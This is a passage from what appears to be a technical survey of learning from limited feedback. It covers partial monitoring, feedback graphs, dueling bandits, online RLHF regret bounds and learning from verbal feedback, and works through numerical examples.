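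When asking for a label carries a loss of 0.2, the learner needs the most labels if the share of spam is close to 0.2, say within $\varepsilon$. Asking then loses at most $\varepsilon$ more per message than using the inbox, so $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels add only about $1/\varepsilon$ to the regret. This equals $\varepsilon T$, the most the learner can lose by choosing the worse of the two on every message, when $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{T}$. The regret is then of order 1,000 over a million messages. The same holds for bandits, where the actions that take longest to rule out are nearly as good as the best one.

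Epsilon-greedy, which wastes rounds in a bandit, is therefore a good method when the informative action is always bad. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that with contexts it still achieves the $T^{2/3}$ rate in globally observable games, and that SquareCB's inverse gap weighting achieves $\sqrt{T}$ in locally observable games. Both results exclude some special cases, such as two actions with identical losses. E2D already had these rates, but in every round it required solving an optimization problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

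One of their applications is a service that can answer a question with a cheap, weak language model or call a strong one. Calling the strong model incurs a loss of 1, and a wrong answer from the weak model incurs a larger loss. The service can find out whether the weak model was right only by calling the strong one. This is a version of *apple tasting*, named after a seller who can check an apple only by biting into it. The game is locally observable because the informative action, calling the strong model, is also one of the two actions that could be best.

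On 12,648 questions, the paper's method had a lower average cost than an earlier method based on confidence bounds. Exploring for a fixed period and then committing has a worse guarantee but was also competitive, which the paper attributes to the small number of questions. Every method's settings were chosen after its total cost was known, so results in a real service would probably be somewhat worse.

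### Feedback graphs

Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, study problems in which taking one action can reveal the losses of others. They draw an arrow from action i to action j if taking i reveals the loss of j. Under bandit feedback each action has only an arrow to itself, and under full feedback all the arrows are present. The minimax regret, up to logarithmic factors, again depends on what the learner can observe:

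| Graph | Condition | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly observable | For each action, either taking it reveals its loss or taking any other action does | $\sqrt{\alpha T}$ |
| Weakly observable | Some action reveals each loss, but the graph is not strongly observable | $\delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Unobservable | No action reveals the loss of some action | $T$ |

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between different members. With ten actions, $\alpha$ is 10 under bandit feedback and 1 under full feedback. $\delta$ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal the losses of all the actions that fail the first condition.

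A learner can have low regret without ever seeing its own reward. Alon and colleagues describe a police officer who chooses one of $K$ places to stand each day. Criminals leave when they see the officer, so the officer never knows whether a crime would have happened there, but a daily report lists the crimes everywhere else. The regret over $T$ days is of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, the same as under full feedback.

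Yet removing two arrows from a graph with full feedback can raise the rate to $T^{2/3}$. Suppose every action except 1 and 2 reveals the loss of action 1. If actions 1 and 2 are nearly equal and the rest are bad, the learner can compare the two only by taking a bad action. The spam filter with expensive labels presents the same difficulty. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026) note in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* that strong observability is equivalent to local observability in these problems.

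Their own result is about learners that are also penalized for each change of action. The penalty raises the regret of bandit learners from order $\sqrt{T}$ to order $T^{2/3}$, because they can compare two actions only by switching between them. They prove that the regret stays at order $\sqrt{T}$ exactly when, in every pair of actions, one reveals the losses of both. For example, if three actions form a cycle in which each reveals its own loss and the next one's, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, although no action reveals all three losses.

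### Choosing when to pay

In other problems, the learner decides separately which action to take and whether to request feedback. For example, a video site can recommend a film without asking for a rating, and asking too often annoys its users. Yevgeny Seldin and colleagues introduced such a model in 2014, with a fixed penalty for each observation, and proved that the optimal regret, including the penalties, is of order $T^{2/3}$.

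*Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) extends this to K actions whose losses are linear in d features of the context. At a price c per observation, its regret bound against an adversary is of order $(cKd)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. In a stochastic environment, the same algorithms have regret that grows logarithmically or slightly faster, because the learner can almost stop buying observations once it is confident, whereas against an adversary it has to keep buying them. Ignoring constants, the adversarial bound for ten actions, ten features and a price of 0.1 is about 22,000 over a million rounds, while buying observations in a stochastic environment costs about 3,500 if the best action is always ahead by at least 0.2. The guarantees require the learner to know the exact distribution of contexts, which a real site would not know.

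Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, limit the number of evaluations instead of putting a price on each one. A service sends each of T prompts to one of K language models and can make at most m evaluations of the answers, using people or a stronger model. At regular intervals, their algorithm evaluates the past prompt that would add most to the determinant from the analysis of LinUCB. If each evaluation covers all the models' answers, the regret is of order $dT/\sqrt{m}$, up to logarithms. If it covers only the answer that the service used, the bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. Therefore m has to grow with T for regret per prompt to go to zero. If each evaluation also has a fixed price, the sum of $T/\sqrt{m}$ and m is smallest when m is of order $T^{2/3}$, which again makes the total of order $T^{2/3}$.

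The experiment used 60,000 prompts, six models and 40 features. With 5,000 evaluations of single answers, regret was 2,296 when the algorithm could look back at earlier prompts and 3,021 when it could evaluate only the current one. When each evaluation covered all six models, looking back made almost no difference (214 compared with 219). The measured regret was then about 0.004 per prompt, while $d/\sqrt{m}$ is 0.57, so the bound would be a poor guide to how many evaluations to use.

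If a mistake can do permanent damage, the learner may need advice before it acts. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in its current state. The paper requires both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent eventually performs as well as the mentor and rarely asks for help.

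### Signals with an unknown meaning

In partial monitoring, the learner knows what each signal implies about the outcome. A smart speaker learning from its owner's gestures doesn't know this at first. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that sees a context, takes an action and receives a rich signal y, such as a video or a recording of brain activity. The learner never sees the reward r, which is 0 or 1.

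The learner searches for a policy $\pi$ together with a *decoder* $\psi$, which turns each signal into a guess at the reward between 0 and 1. The main assumption is that once the reward is fixed, the signal doesn't depend on the context or the action. If $V(\pi)$ is the true average reward of the policy, its average decoded reward is then

$$V(\pi,\psi) = \mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r=0] + V(\pi)\,\Delta_\psi, \qquad \Delta_\psi = \mathbb{E}[\psi(y)\mid r=1] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(y)\mid r=0].$$

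Subtracting the same quantity for a policy that acts at random gives

$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{rand}},\psi) = \big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{rand}})\big)\,\Delta_\psi.$$

The learner can measure everything on the left-hand side. The decoder's errors affect every policy in the same way, so even a poor decoder ranks policies correctly as long as $\Delta_\psi$ is positive. Without the independence assumption, the ranking can be wrong. If loud music makes the owner tap a foot whether or not they like it, the speaker could increase the tapping just by playing louder songs.

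A decoder that swaps good and bad also makes the product positive when paired with a policy worse than random. To rule this out, Xie and colleagues assume that random actions usually fail. Suppose one song in ten is right for each request, and the owner hums when pleased and sighs otherwise. Random play gets hums 10% of the time. A speaker that treats hums as rewards can raise that to 100%, a gain of 0.9. One that treats sighs as rewards can raise their share only from 90% to 100%, a gain of 0.1. The learner correctly chooses hums because they allow the larger gain. With two songs, both gains are 0.5, so it can't tell which signal is good. Under these assumptions, their algorithm has regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for K actions, after an initial period of random exploration. The constant is larger if the signals are hard to decode.

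Later work weakened the independence assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the signal depend on the action as well as the reward, but not on the context. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the signal depend on the context, so different users can react differently. The paper also allows several steps before the signal arrives, as when a chatbot asks questions before answering.

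Their method takes random final actions and trains a model to guess from the signal which action the learner took. If only one action in ten is good, a signal of success identifies the action taken, while a signal of failure leaves nine equally likely. How well the model can guess the action therefore indicates the reward, even if every user has different signals. The regret is at most of order $T^{3/4}$. The method needs most actions to be bad in every state where the choice matters. If all actions in some state are equally good, the signals there can't reveal the reward, so the designer has to specify it in advance.

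### What the signals have to distinguish

In all these problems, low regret requires feedback that distinguishes environments with different best actions. If every action produces the same distribution of signals in two environments, any learner behaves the same way in both. If every action also has regret at least $\Delta$ per round in one environment or the other, the learner's regret is at least $\Delta T/2$ in one of them. This happens with the spam filter that can't ask, with an action whose loss no other action reveals, and with hums and sighs when there are only two songs. In the game that defines the DEC, the distance between the two environments is zero, so nature incurs no penalty for choosing the one where the learner's decision does worse.

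The learner doesn't have to identify the environment completely. If asking incurs a loss of 0.2, the inbox is the best choice whether 5% or 10% of messages are spam, so the filter doesn't need to distinguish these two rates. In finite games the condition is equivalent to global observability, so it is enough for regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The condition also applies when the signal is a person's choice between two answers or a written comment. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* that low regret is impossible if written feedback has no connection to the reward.

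## Learning from comparisons and human preferences

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that people find it easier to compare two answers than to score each one. A comparison gives only a noisy signal of which answer has the higher reward, without revealing either reward.

### Dueling bandits

In a *dueling bandit*, the learner proposes two options in each round and sees which one a person prefers. For example, a news site could show two headlines side by side and record which one the reader clicks.

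The most common model of such choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Each option a has a hidden reward r(a), and a person prefers a to b with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the rewards are equal, each option wins half the time. An option whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. Adding the same number to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so the learner can't learn the rewards themselves. It doesn't need to, since regret also depends only on differences.

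Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as the average shortfall of the two options. If the learner proposes $a_t$ and $b_t$ in round t, and $r^*$ is the highest reward, then

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{(r^* - r(a_t)) + (r^* - r(b_t))}{2}.$$

A round adds no regret only if both options are optimal. If there is a single optimal option, the learner can avoid regret only by comparing it with itself, which gives no information.

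### Preferences that form a cycle

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the options always have a consistent order, but the majority preferences of a group may not. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each user is consistent, but two-thirds of users prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so no reward function can reproduce the majority preferences.

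The *general preference model* therefore has no rewards and allows any win probabilities that satisfy $P(a \succ b) + P(b \succ a) = 1$. Since there may be no option that beats all the others, regret needs a different benchmark. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time, which is an equilibrium of a game between two policies. In the example, this policy picks each answer a third of the time. The regret in a round is 1/2 minus the learner's win rate against its strongest opponent. If the learner always proposes A, its strongest opponent always proposes C, so the learner wins a third of the time and its regret is 1/6 per round.

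### Comparisons between very unequal options

A comparison between a very good option and a very bad one carries little information, because the result is nearly certain. Suppose the learner has a good answer B and wants to know whether a new answer C is equally good or has a reward 1 higher. If it compares C with B, C wins 50% of the time if they are equally good and 73% if C is better. If it instead compares C with a poor answer whose reward is 5 below B's, those rates become 99.3% and 99.8%. Telling 99.3% from 99.8% takes about 50 times as many comparisons as telling 50% from 73%. If the poor answer's reward is 10 below B's, it takes about 7,000 times as many.

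Regret bounds include this effect through a constant $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/\sigma'(z)$ over all possible reward differences $z$. It is about 5 if rewards differ by at most 1, and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. When the range of the rewards, $r_{\max}$, is large, $\kappa$ grows like $e^{r_{\max}}$. Logistic models of very low click rates have the same problem.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues study reinforcement learning where a person compares two whole runs of a task. Their algorithm estimates the reward function from past comparisons and draws a random reward function near the estimate, much like posterior sampling. It then finds a good policy for that function, and the person compares a run of this policy with a run of the previous one. For rewards that are linear in $d$ features, the regret bound is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, up to logarithms. Under a logistic model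 of the person's choices, $\kappa$ grows roughly exponentially with the largest possible difference in reward between two runs, so raising that difference from 1 to 10 multiplies the bound by about 66.

### Online reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences. In the online version, the model keeps generating new answers for people to compare during training:

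1. A prompt arrives.
2. The learner generates two answers.
3. A person, or another model standing in for one, picks the better answer.
4. The learner updates its policy.

This is a dueling bandit whose contexts are prompts and whose actions are answers. The objective again includes a penalty for departing from the reference policy, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The learner maximizes

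$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi}\big[r(x,a)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $1/\eta$ is the strength of the penalty, written as $\beta$ in the earlier discussion of pretrained models, so a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, explain that practitioners use the penalty partly because RLHF can damage abilities the model already has. It also limits how far the policy can exploit errors in a learned reward function.

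The best policy under this objective has a closed form, called the *Gibbs policy*:

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{\eta r(x,a)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has a good answer with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference policy gives the good answer 10% of the time. The Gibbs policy gives it 23% of the time with $\eta = 1$ and 99.96% of the time with $\eta = 10$.

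Regret in this setting is the sum of $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)$ over the rounds, so it compares the learner with the regularized optimum $\pi^*$, not with the highest reward. In the example with $\eta = 1$, a learner that plays $\pi^*$ has no regularized regret, yet it gives the bad answer 77% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds it earns about 7,700 less reward than it would by always giving the good answer. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret may not have optimal regret in the ordinary sense.

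Many of the algorithms below also draw the second answer in each pair from the reference policy and do not count it in the regret. In a live service, half the answers users see would then be no better than before training.

### Optimistic methods

Rearranging the Gibbs formula gives

$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi^*(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\right].$$

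Every policy therefore implies a set of reward differences, so *direct preference optimization* (DPO) can fit a policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Online DPO repeats the fit as new comparisons arrive and explores only through the randomness of its current policy.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can explore too little even with two actions, if the reference policy rarely takes the better one. With $\eta = 100$, it can stay at least 1/8 below the regularized optimum for more than 130,000 rounds, and this number grows exponentially with $\eta$.

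Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO objective. The term favours policies that make past answers from the reference policy less likely, which moves probability towards answers that the learner has seen less often. The average regret per round is at most of order

$$e^{2r_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C\ln|\Pi|}{T}},$$

leaving out some smaller factors. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and C is their coverability, which can be small even if the reference policy almost never gives the best answer. The bound has no factor that is exponential in $\eta$. In a preliminary evaluation, XPO matched versions of DPO while using significantly less preference data.

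### Choosing what to compare with

The factor $e^{2r_{\max}}$ in this bound comes from uninformative comparisons. XPO compares each new answer with one from the reference policy, and if that policy is poor, the new answer nearly always wins.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that this weakness is real, not just a result of loose analysis. In their example, one answer has reward 0 and two others have rewards $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max} - 2$. The reference policy nearly always gives the answer with reward 0, and both of the others beat it in almost every comparison, so the learner can't tell which of the two is better. With $r_{\max} = 10$, the learner can remain unable to tell them apart for about 11,000 rounds.

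Drawing both answers from the current policy can be even worse. In another example, the best answer has reward 1 and two others have reward 0. An earlier optimistic method looks for answers that might be much better than a fixed baseline, which here usually gives the best answer. If the first comparison leaves out the best answer, both bad answers look promising because the learner has never compared them with it. The learner then keeps comparing the two bad answers with each other, which doesn't show how they compare with the best one. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta = 20$, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for about 240 million rounds.

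Both problems can be fixed by letting the comparison answers improve along with the policy. Li and Yan compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. For problems without prompts, their regret is of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ with $\beta = 1/\eta$, and the other factors are polynomial. The exponent is 2/3 for $\beta = 1$ but only 0.505 for $\beta = 0.02$. They conjecture that removing the exponential factors unavoidably makes regret grow faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

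*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the comparison policy fixed for a period and then replaces it with the newly trained one. If the new answers earn at most 1 more reward than the comparison answers, their shortfall in reward is at most $20r_{\max}$ times their shortfall in win rate, so the comparisons are still informative. If they earn over 1 more, the next comparison policy will be much better than the last, which can happen only about $r_{\max}$ times because rewards span only $r_{\max}$. The number of comparisons needed is therefore polynomial in $r_{\max}$, although Xie and colleagues had described the exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

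### Logarithmic regret under the penalty

The bound for XPO gives total regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, as in an ordinary bandit. The penalty makes a much lower rate possible. Substituting the Gibbs formula into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

If the learner plays the Gibbs policy for estimated rewards that are wrong by about $\varepsilon$, the logarithms of its probabilities are wrong by about $\eta\varepsilon$. For small errors, the KL divergence grows with the square of the error in the logarithms, so the regret in the round is of order $\eta\varepsilon^2$. In an ordinary bandit, an error of $\varepsilon$ can make the learner choose the wrong action and lose about $\varepsilon$.

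After t rounds, $\varepsilon$ is typically of order $1/\sqrt{t}$. Over a million rounds, $1/\sqrt{t}$ adds up to about 2,000, while $1/t$ adds up to about 14.

Zhao and colleagues used optimism to prove the first logarithmic bound of this kind for online learning without assumptions about coverage. Their bound on regret is of order $\eta\, d_E \ln(|\mathcal{F}|T)$, where $d_E$ is a version of the eluder dimension and $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of reward functions. The proof is for observed rewards, but they expect it to extend easily to comparisons.

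For $A$ unrelated actions with observed rewards, Ji and colleagues prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on regret. Up to other logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order $\eta A\ln^2 T$ and at least of order $\eta A\ln T$ for moderate $\eta$. When $\eta$ exceeds $\sqrt{T/A}$, about 316 for ten actions and a million rounds, the rate is $\sqrt{AT}$, the same as without a penalty.

These results are consistent with the lower bound of order $\sqrt{AT}$ for ordinary bandits. A learner that treats an ordinary bandit as a regularized one with a very weak penalty generally needs $\eta$ of order $\sqrt{T}$ to bring the regularized optimum's reward within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the highest reward. With $\eta$ that large, $\eta A\ln T$ is no smaller than $\sqrt{AT}$.

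### Why greedy sampling works

Wu and colleagues proved that logarithmic regret is possible without optimism, meaning without adding a bonus for uncertainty. Their algorithm fits a reward function to all the comparisons so far, then draws the next answer from the Gibbs policy for that function. For general preferences, it fits the win probabilities and uses the equilibrium policy instead. The best earlier bound for general preferences was of order $\sqrt{T}$.

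This greedy method succeeds because the penalty ensures that the policy keeps trying every answer the reference policy can give. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $e^{\eta r}$ lies between 1 and $e^\eta$, and so does $Z(x)$. The Gibbs policy for any such reward function therefore gives each answer a probability between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its reference probability. With $\eta = 1$, an answer that the reference policy gives 10% of the time keeps a probability of at least about 3.7%, however low its estimated reward.

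In the earlier two-action example, the greedy learner could stop taking the better action forever after one failure. Suppose the reference policy takes both actions equally often and $\eta = 1$. After the failure, the estimated rewards are 1/2 for the worse action and 0 for the better one. The Gibbs policy still takes the better action 38% of the time, so the learner soon corrects its estimate.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, used this property to remove the eluder dimension from the bound. With observed rewards or Bradley–Terry preferences, greedy sampling has regret of order

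$$\eta\, e^{2\eta}\,\ln T\,\ln(|\mathcal{F}|T/\delta)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof has three steps:

1. The regret in a round is at most $\eta$ times the expected squared error of the reward estimate, under a Gibbs policy that lies between the learner's and the optimal one.
2. The estimate's total squared error under all the policies used so far is of order $\ln(|\mathcal{F}|T/\delta)$. Any two Gibbs policies differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$ in the probability of any answer, so the expected squared error in round t is at most of order $e^{2\eta}\ln(|\mathcal{F}|T/\delta)/t$.
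3. Adding up $1/t$ over the rounds gives the factor of $\ln T$.

The eluder dimension isn't needed here because the past data already cover every answer the next policy might give, but the argument requires prompts to come from a fixed distribution. For general preferences, the factor $e^{2\eta}$ becomes $e^{3\eta}$.

The result is consistent with the example of a million actions, where one has reward 1, the rest have reward 1/2, and every learner needs a long search. With a uniform reference policy and $\eta = 1$, the regularized optimum takes the good action less than twice in a million rounds on average, so a learner that never finds it has almost no regularized regret. For the optimum to take the good action half the time, $\eta$ would have to be about 28. Then $e^{2\eta}$ would be about $10^{24}$, so the bound is useful only when competing with the regularized optimum doesn't require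 finding the good action.

### Other penalties

Greedy sampling can also have low regret when the penalty isn't a KL divergence. Lee and colleagues consider any *strongly convex* penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic function. They model the win probability as a function of $\phi(a)^{\top}\Theta\,\phi(b)$, where $\phi(a)$ lists d features of answer a and $\Theta$ is an unknown matrix. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of this expression, and the model allows cycles. Using only this symmetry and the curvature of the penalty, they prove that the regret in a round is at most proportional to the squared error in the estimate of $\Theta$.

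Some of these penalties can favour policies that use only a few actions, so the argument that every action stays in play no longer applies in general. Lee and colleagues instead assume that the features of the available answers cover the feature space well enough, as measured by a constant $C_{\min}$. Greedy sampling then has regret of at most order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\eta d^4\ln^2T}{C_{\min}},\; \frac{d^2\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}\Big\},$$

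up to further logarithmic factors. Neither term is exponential in $\eta$, but the dependence on d is steep. With ten features and both $\eta$ and $C_{\min}$ equal to 1, the first term becomes the smaller one only after about two billion rounds (ignoring constants).

### When the penalty is weak

Under the KL penalty, the drawback of greedy sampling is the factor $e^{2\eta}$ in its regret bound. The corresponding optimistic bound for observed rewards has the eluder dimension in place of $e^{2\eta}\ln T$. The table shows how large the eluder dimension must be for greedy sampling to have the smaller bound over a million rounds, ignoring constants. The last column gives the probability, in the two-action example, that greedy sampling takes the better action right after its first failure.

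| $\eta$ | $e^{2\eta}$ | Greedy bound is smaller if the eluder dimension exceeds | Probability of trying the better action again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 38 | 44% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 102 | 38% |
| 3 | 403 | 5,600 | 18% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 304,000 | 8% |
| 10 | 485 million | 6.7 billion | 0.7% |

As the penalty weakens, the optimistic bound grows only in proportion to $\eta$ and never exceeds order $\sqrt{d_E\,T\ln(|\mathcal{F}|T)}$. Wang and colleagues prove similar optimistic bounds for both kinds of preference feedback.

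These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that greedy sampling does worse. But online DPO is also greedy, though it draws both answers from its current policy. The two-action example of Xie and colleagues shows that it can need a number of rounds exponential in $\eta$, so some exponential dependence seems hard to avoid without deliberate exploration.

The experiments so far are small. Wang and colleagues tested three contexts and three actions with observed rewards. They found that greedy sampling had much lower regret than optimism for small and moderate $\eta$, but higher regret for large $\eta$. Wu and colleagues tested six actions with preference feedback at $\eta = 1$, and found that greedy sampling did slightly worse than optimism.

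Penalties in practice can be far weaker than those in the top rows of the table. Li and Yan cite a best value of $\beta$ between about 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, which corresponds to $\eta$ between 50 and 100. Even if its rewards had a range of only 1, $e^{2\eta}$ would be at least $10^{43}$, so the greedy bound would be too large to give a useful guarantee for training at that scale.

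## Learning from feedback in words

When a person picks the better of two answers, the learner gets at most one bit of information, but a sentence can contain far more. If someone turns down a film by saying "I wanted something from the 90s", the learner can rule out every film from other decades, including thousands it never suggested.

Feedback in words sometimes carries no more information than a reward. In *TextBandit* (2025), a language model plays an ordinary bandit and, after each choice, reads whether it earned a token, which is just the reward written as a sentence. A useful complexity measure therefore has to depend on what the learner can infer about the reward from the words.

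### Hypotheses and a verifier

Xu and colleagues describe the problem as a bandit with a hidden reward. In each round the learner takes an action a and reads a comment o, whose distribution depends on the action. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1. The learner never sees this reward, but it counts towards the regret.

The model class is a set of *hypotheses*, each a text describing one possible environment, such as "this user likes fantasy films made since 2000". A hypothesis $\eta$ determines a reward function $r_\eta$ and, for every action, a distribution of comments. As usual, one hypothesis in the class is true.

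Nobody can write down a table of signals for English, as partial monitoring requires, so Xu and colleagues use a *verifier*, which checks hypotheses against comments. The verifier's loss $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if comment o on action a is consistent with hypothesis $\eta$. They make three assumptions:

- **Known reward mapping.** Given any hypothesis, the learner can work out the reward of each action under it.
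- **Access to the verifier.** The learner can compute the loss for any action, comment and hypothesis.
- **Unbiased feedback.** Whichever hypothesis is true, no other hypothesis has a lower expected loss on any action.

A hypothesis that passes the verifier may still be false. In an example from the paper, the learner guesses the result of a coin toss, and the three hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. When the learner guesses heads and reads "match", the verifier gives a loss of 1 to the first hypothesis and a loss of 0 to the other two, although only one of those two can be true.

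This verifier detects only impossible outcomes, which may not be enough to identify the right hypothesis. Suppose the probability of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9. Heads and tails are possible under both hypotheses, so the verifier always assigns both hypotheses a loss of 0. The learner can never use these losses to choose between them, even though the feedback is unbiased and reveals the reward. The three assumptions therefore don't guarantee low regret on their own. A guarantee also needs a measure of how much information the verifier extracts from the feedback.

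### The transfer eluder dimension

The ordinary eluder dimension counts how often an action's reward can surprise a learner that has seen the rewards of earlier actions. Xu and colleagues replace the earlier rewards with earlier comments. They consider sequences of actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ such that for every i there are two hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$ with

$$|r_\eta(a_i) - r_{\eta'}(a_i)| > \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j<i}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\eta'}[\ell(a_j,o,\eta)] - \min_{\eta''}\mathbb{E}_{\eta'}[\ell(a_j,o,\eta'')]\Big) \le \varepsilon^2.$$

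Here $\mathbb{E}_{\eta'}$ is the average over the comments that people would make if $\eta'$ were true. The term in large brackets is the *excess loss* of $\eta$, which is how much its verifier loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis. So $\eta$ fits nearly everything the learner has read but is still wrong about the reward of the next action. The *transfer eluder dimension* is the length of the longest such sequence over all scales no smaller than $\varepsilon$. The ordinary eluder dimension uses the squared reward difference $(r_\eta(a_j) - r_{\eta'}(a_j))^2$ instead of the excess loss.

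For the coin with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, the excess loss is always zero, but the expected rewards differ by 0.8. The sequence can go on forever, so the dimension is infinite. Random text has the same effect.

### Four kinds of feedback on one problem

Suppose the learner has to find a solution with five reasoning steps and ten options for each step. Of the 100,000 possible solutions, only the one with every step right earns a reward. Xu and colleagues bound the dimension for four kinds of feedback. The last column gives the largest number of failed attempts a sensible learner makes.

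| Feedback on a wrong solution | Dimension with S options and L steps, up to constants | With 10 options and 5 steps | Failed attempts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is wrong | $S^L$ | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| The position of the first wrong step | $SL$ | 50 | 45 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 | 5 |
| The full correct solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A comment that the first mistake is in step 3 confirms steps 1 and 2, so the learner can solve the problem one step at a time, trying at most nine wrong options per step. If the comment also corrects the mistake, the learner doesn't have to guess at that step again.

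Most of the saving in attempts comes from pointing out where the mistake is. Writing out the full solution saves at most 44 more attempts, and it may be much more work for the person giving the feedback.

The dimension can also be 1 when the comment doesn't state the answer. In another example from the paper, the learner looks for a hidden string of binary digits, and the comment marks each digit of the learner's guess as right or wrong. After one guess, the learner can find the string by flipping the wrong digits. If the learner were only rewarded for guessing the whole string, it could need about a million guesses for a string of 20 digits.

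### When words are at least as good as rewards

Xu and colleagues call feedback *discriminative* if there is a constant C such that, for every action and every pair of hypotheses,

$$(r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a))^2 \le C \times \text{excess loss of } \eta' \text{ when } \eta \text{ is true}.$$

In other words, whenever two hypotheses disagree about a reward, the verifier can use the comments to tell them apart. The paper proves that the transfer eluder dimension is then no larger than the ordinary one, after multiplying the loss by C. The inequality implies that a hypothesis with small excess loss on the past comments is nearly right about the past rewards. Every sequence of surprises for a learner that reads comments is therefore also a sequence of surprises for one that sees rewards.

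For example, if the feedback is a product review with a star rating and the reward is the average rating, the verifier can use the squared difference between the review's rating and the rating the hypothesis predicts as its loss. The excess loss then equals the squared difference in reward, so C is 1. This verifier uses only the rating, and one that also used the reviewer's complaints could rule out hypotheses faster.

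The result compares dimensions rather than regret, and the general regret bound for learning from words grows faster with T than the bound for learning from rewards. If the comments contain the reward, a learner can avoid the faster growth by extracting the reward and running an ordinary bandit algorithm.

Feedback can also be useful without being discriminative. For example, a demonstration shows what to do but not how much reward that action earns. Interaction-grounded learning can't use this information because it treats everything in the signal except the reward as a distraction.

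### HELiX

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, begins with a random action. In each later round it does the following:

1. It computes every hypothesis's average loss on all the comments so far, and eliminates those whose average is more than a small allowance above the lowest.
2. It looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret under the surviving hypotheses, which means solving
$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\eta}\,\big[r_\eta(\pi_\eta) - r_\eta(\pi)\big],$$
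where $\pi_\eta$ is the best policy under $\eta$.
3. If this value is zero, some action is optimal under every surviving hypothesis. HELiX takes such an action.
4. Otherwise it explores optimistically, taking the action with the highest reward under any surviving hypothesis.

If the true hypothesis survives, a consensus action has no regret. Later eliminations can't break the consensus, so the regret stops growing.

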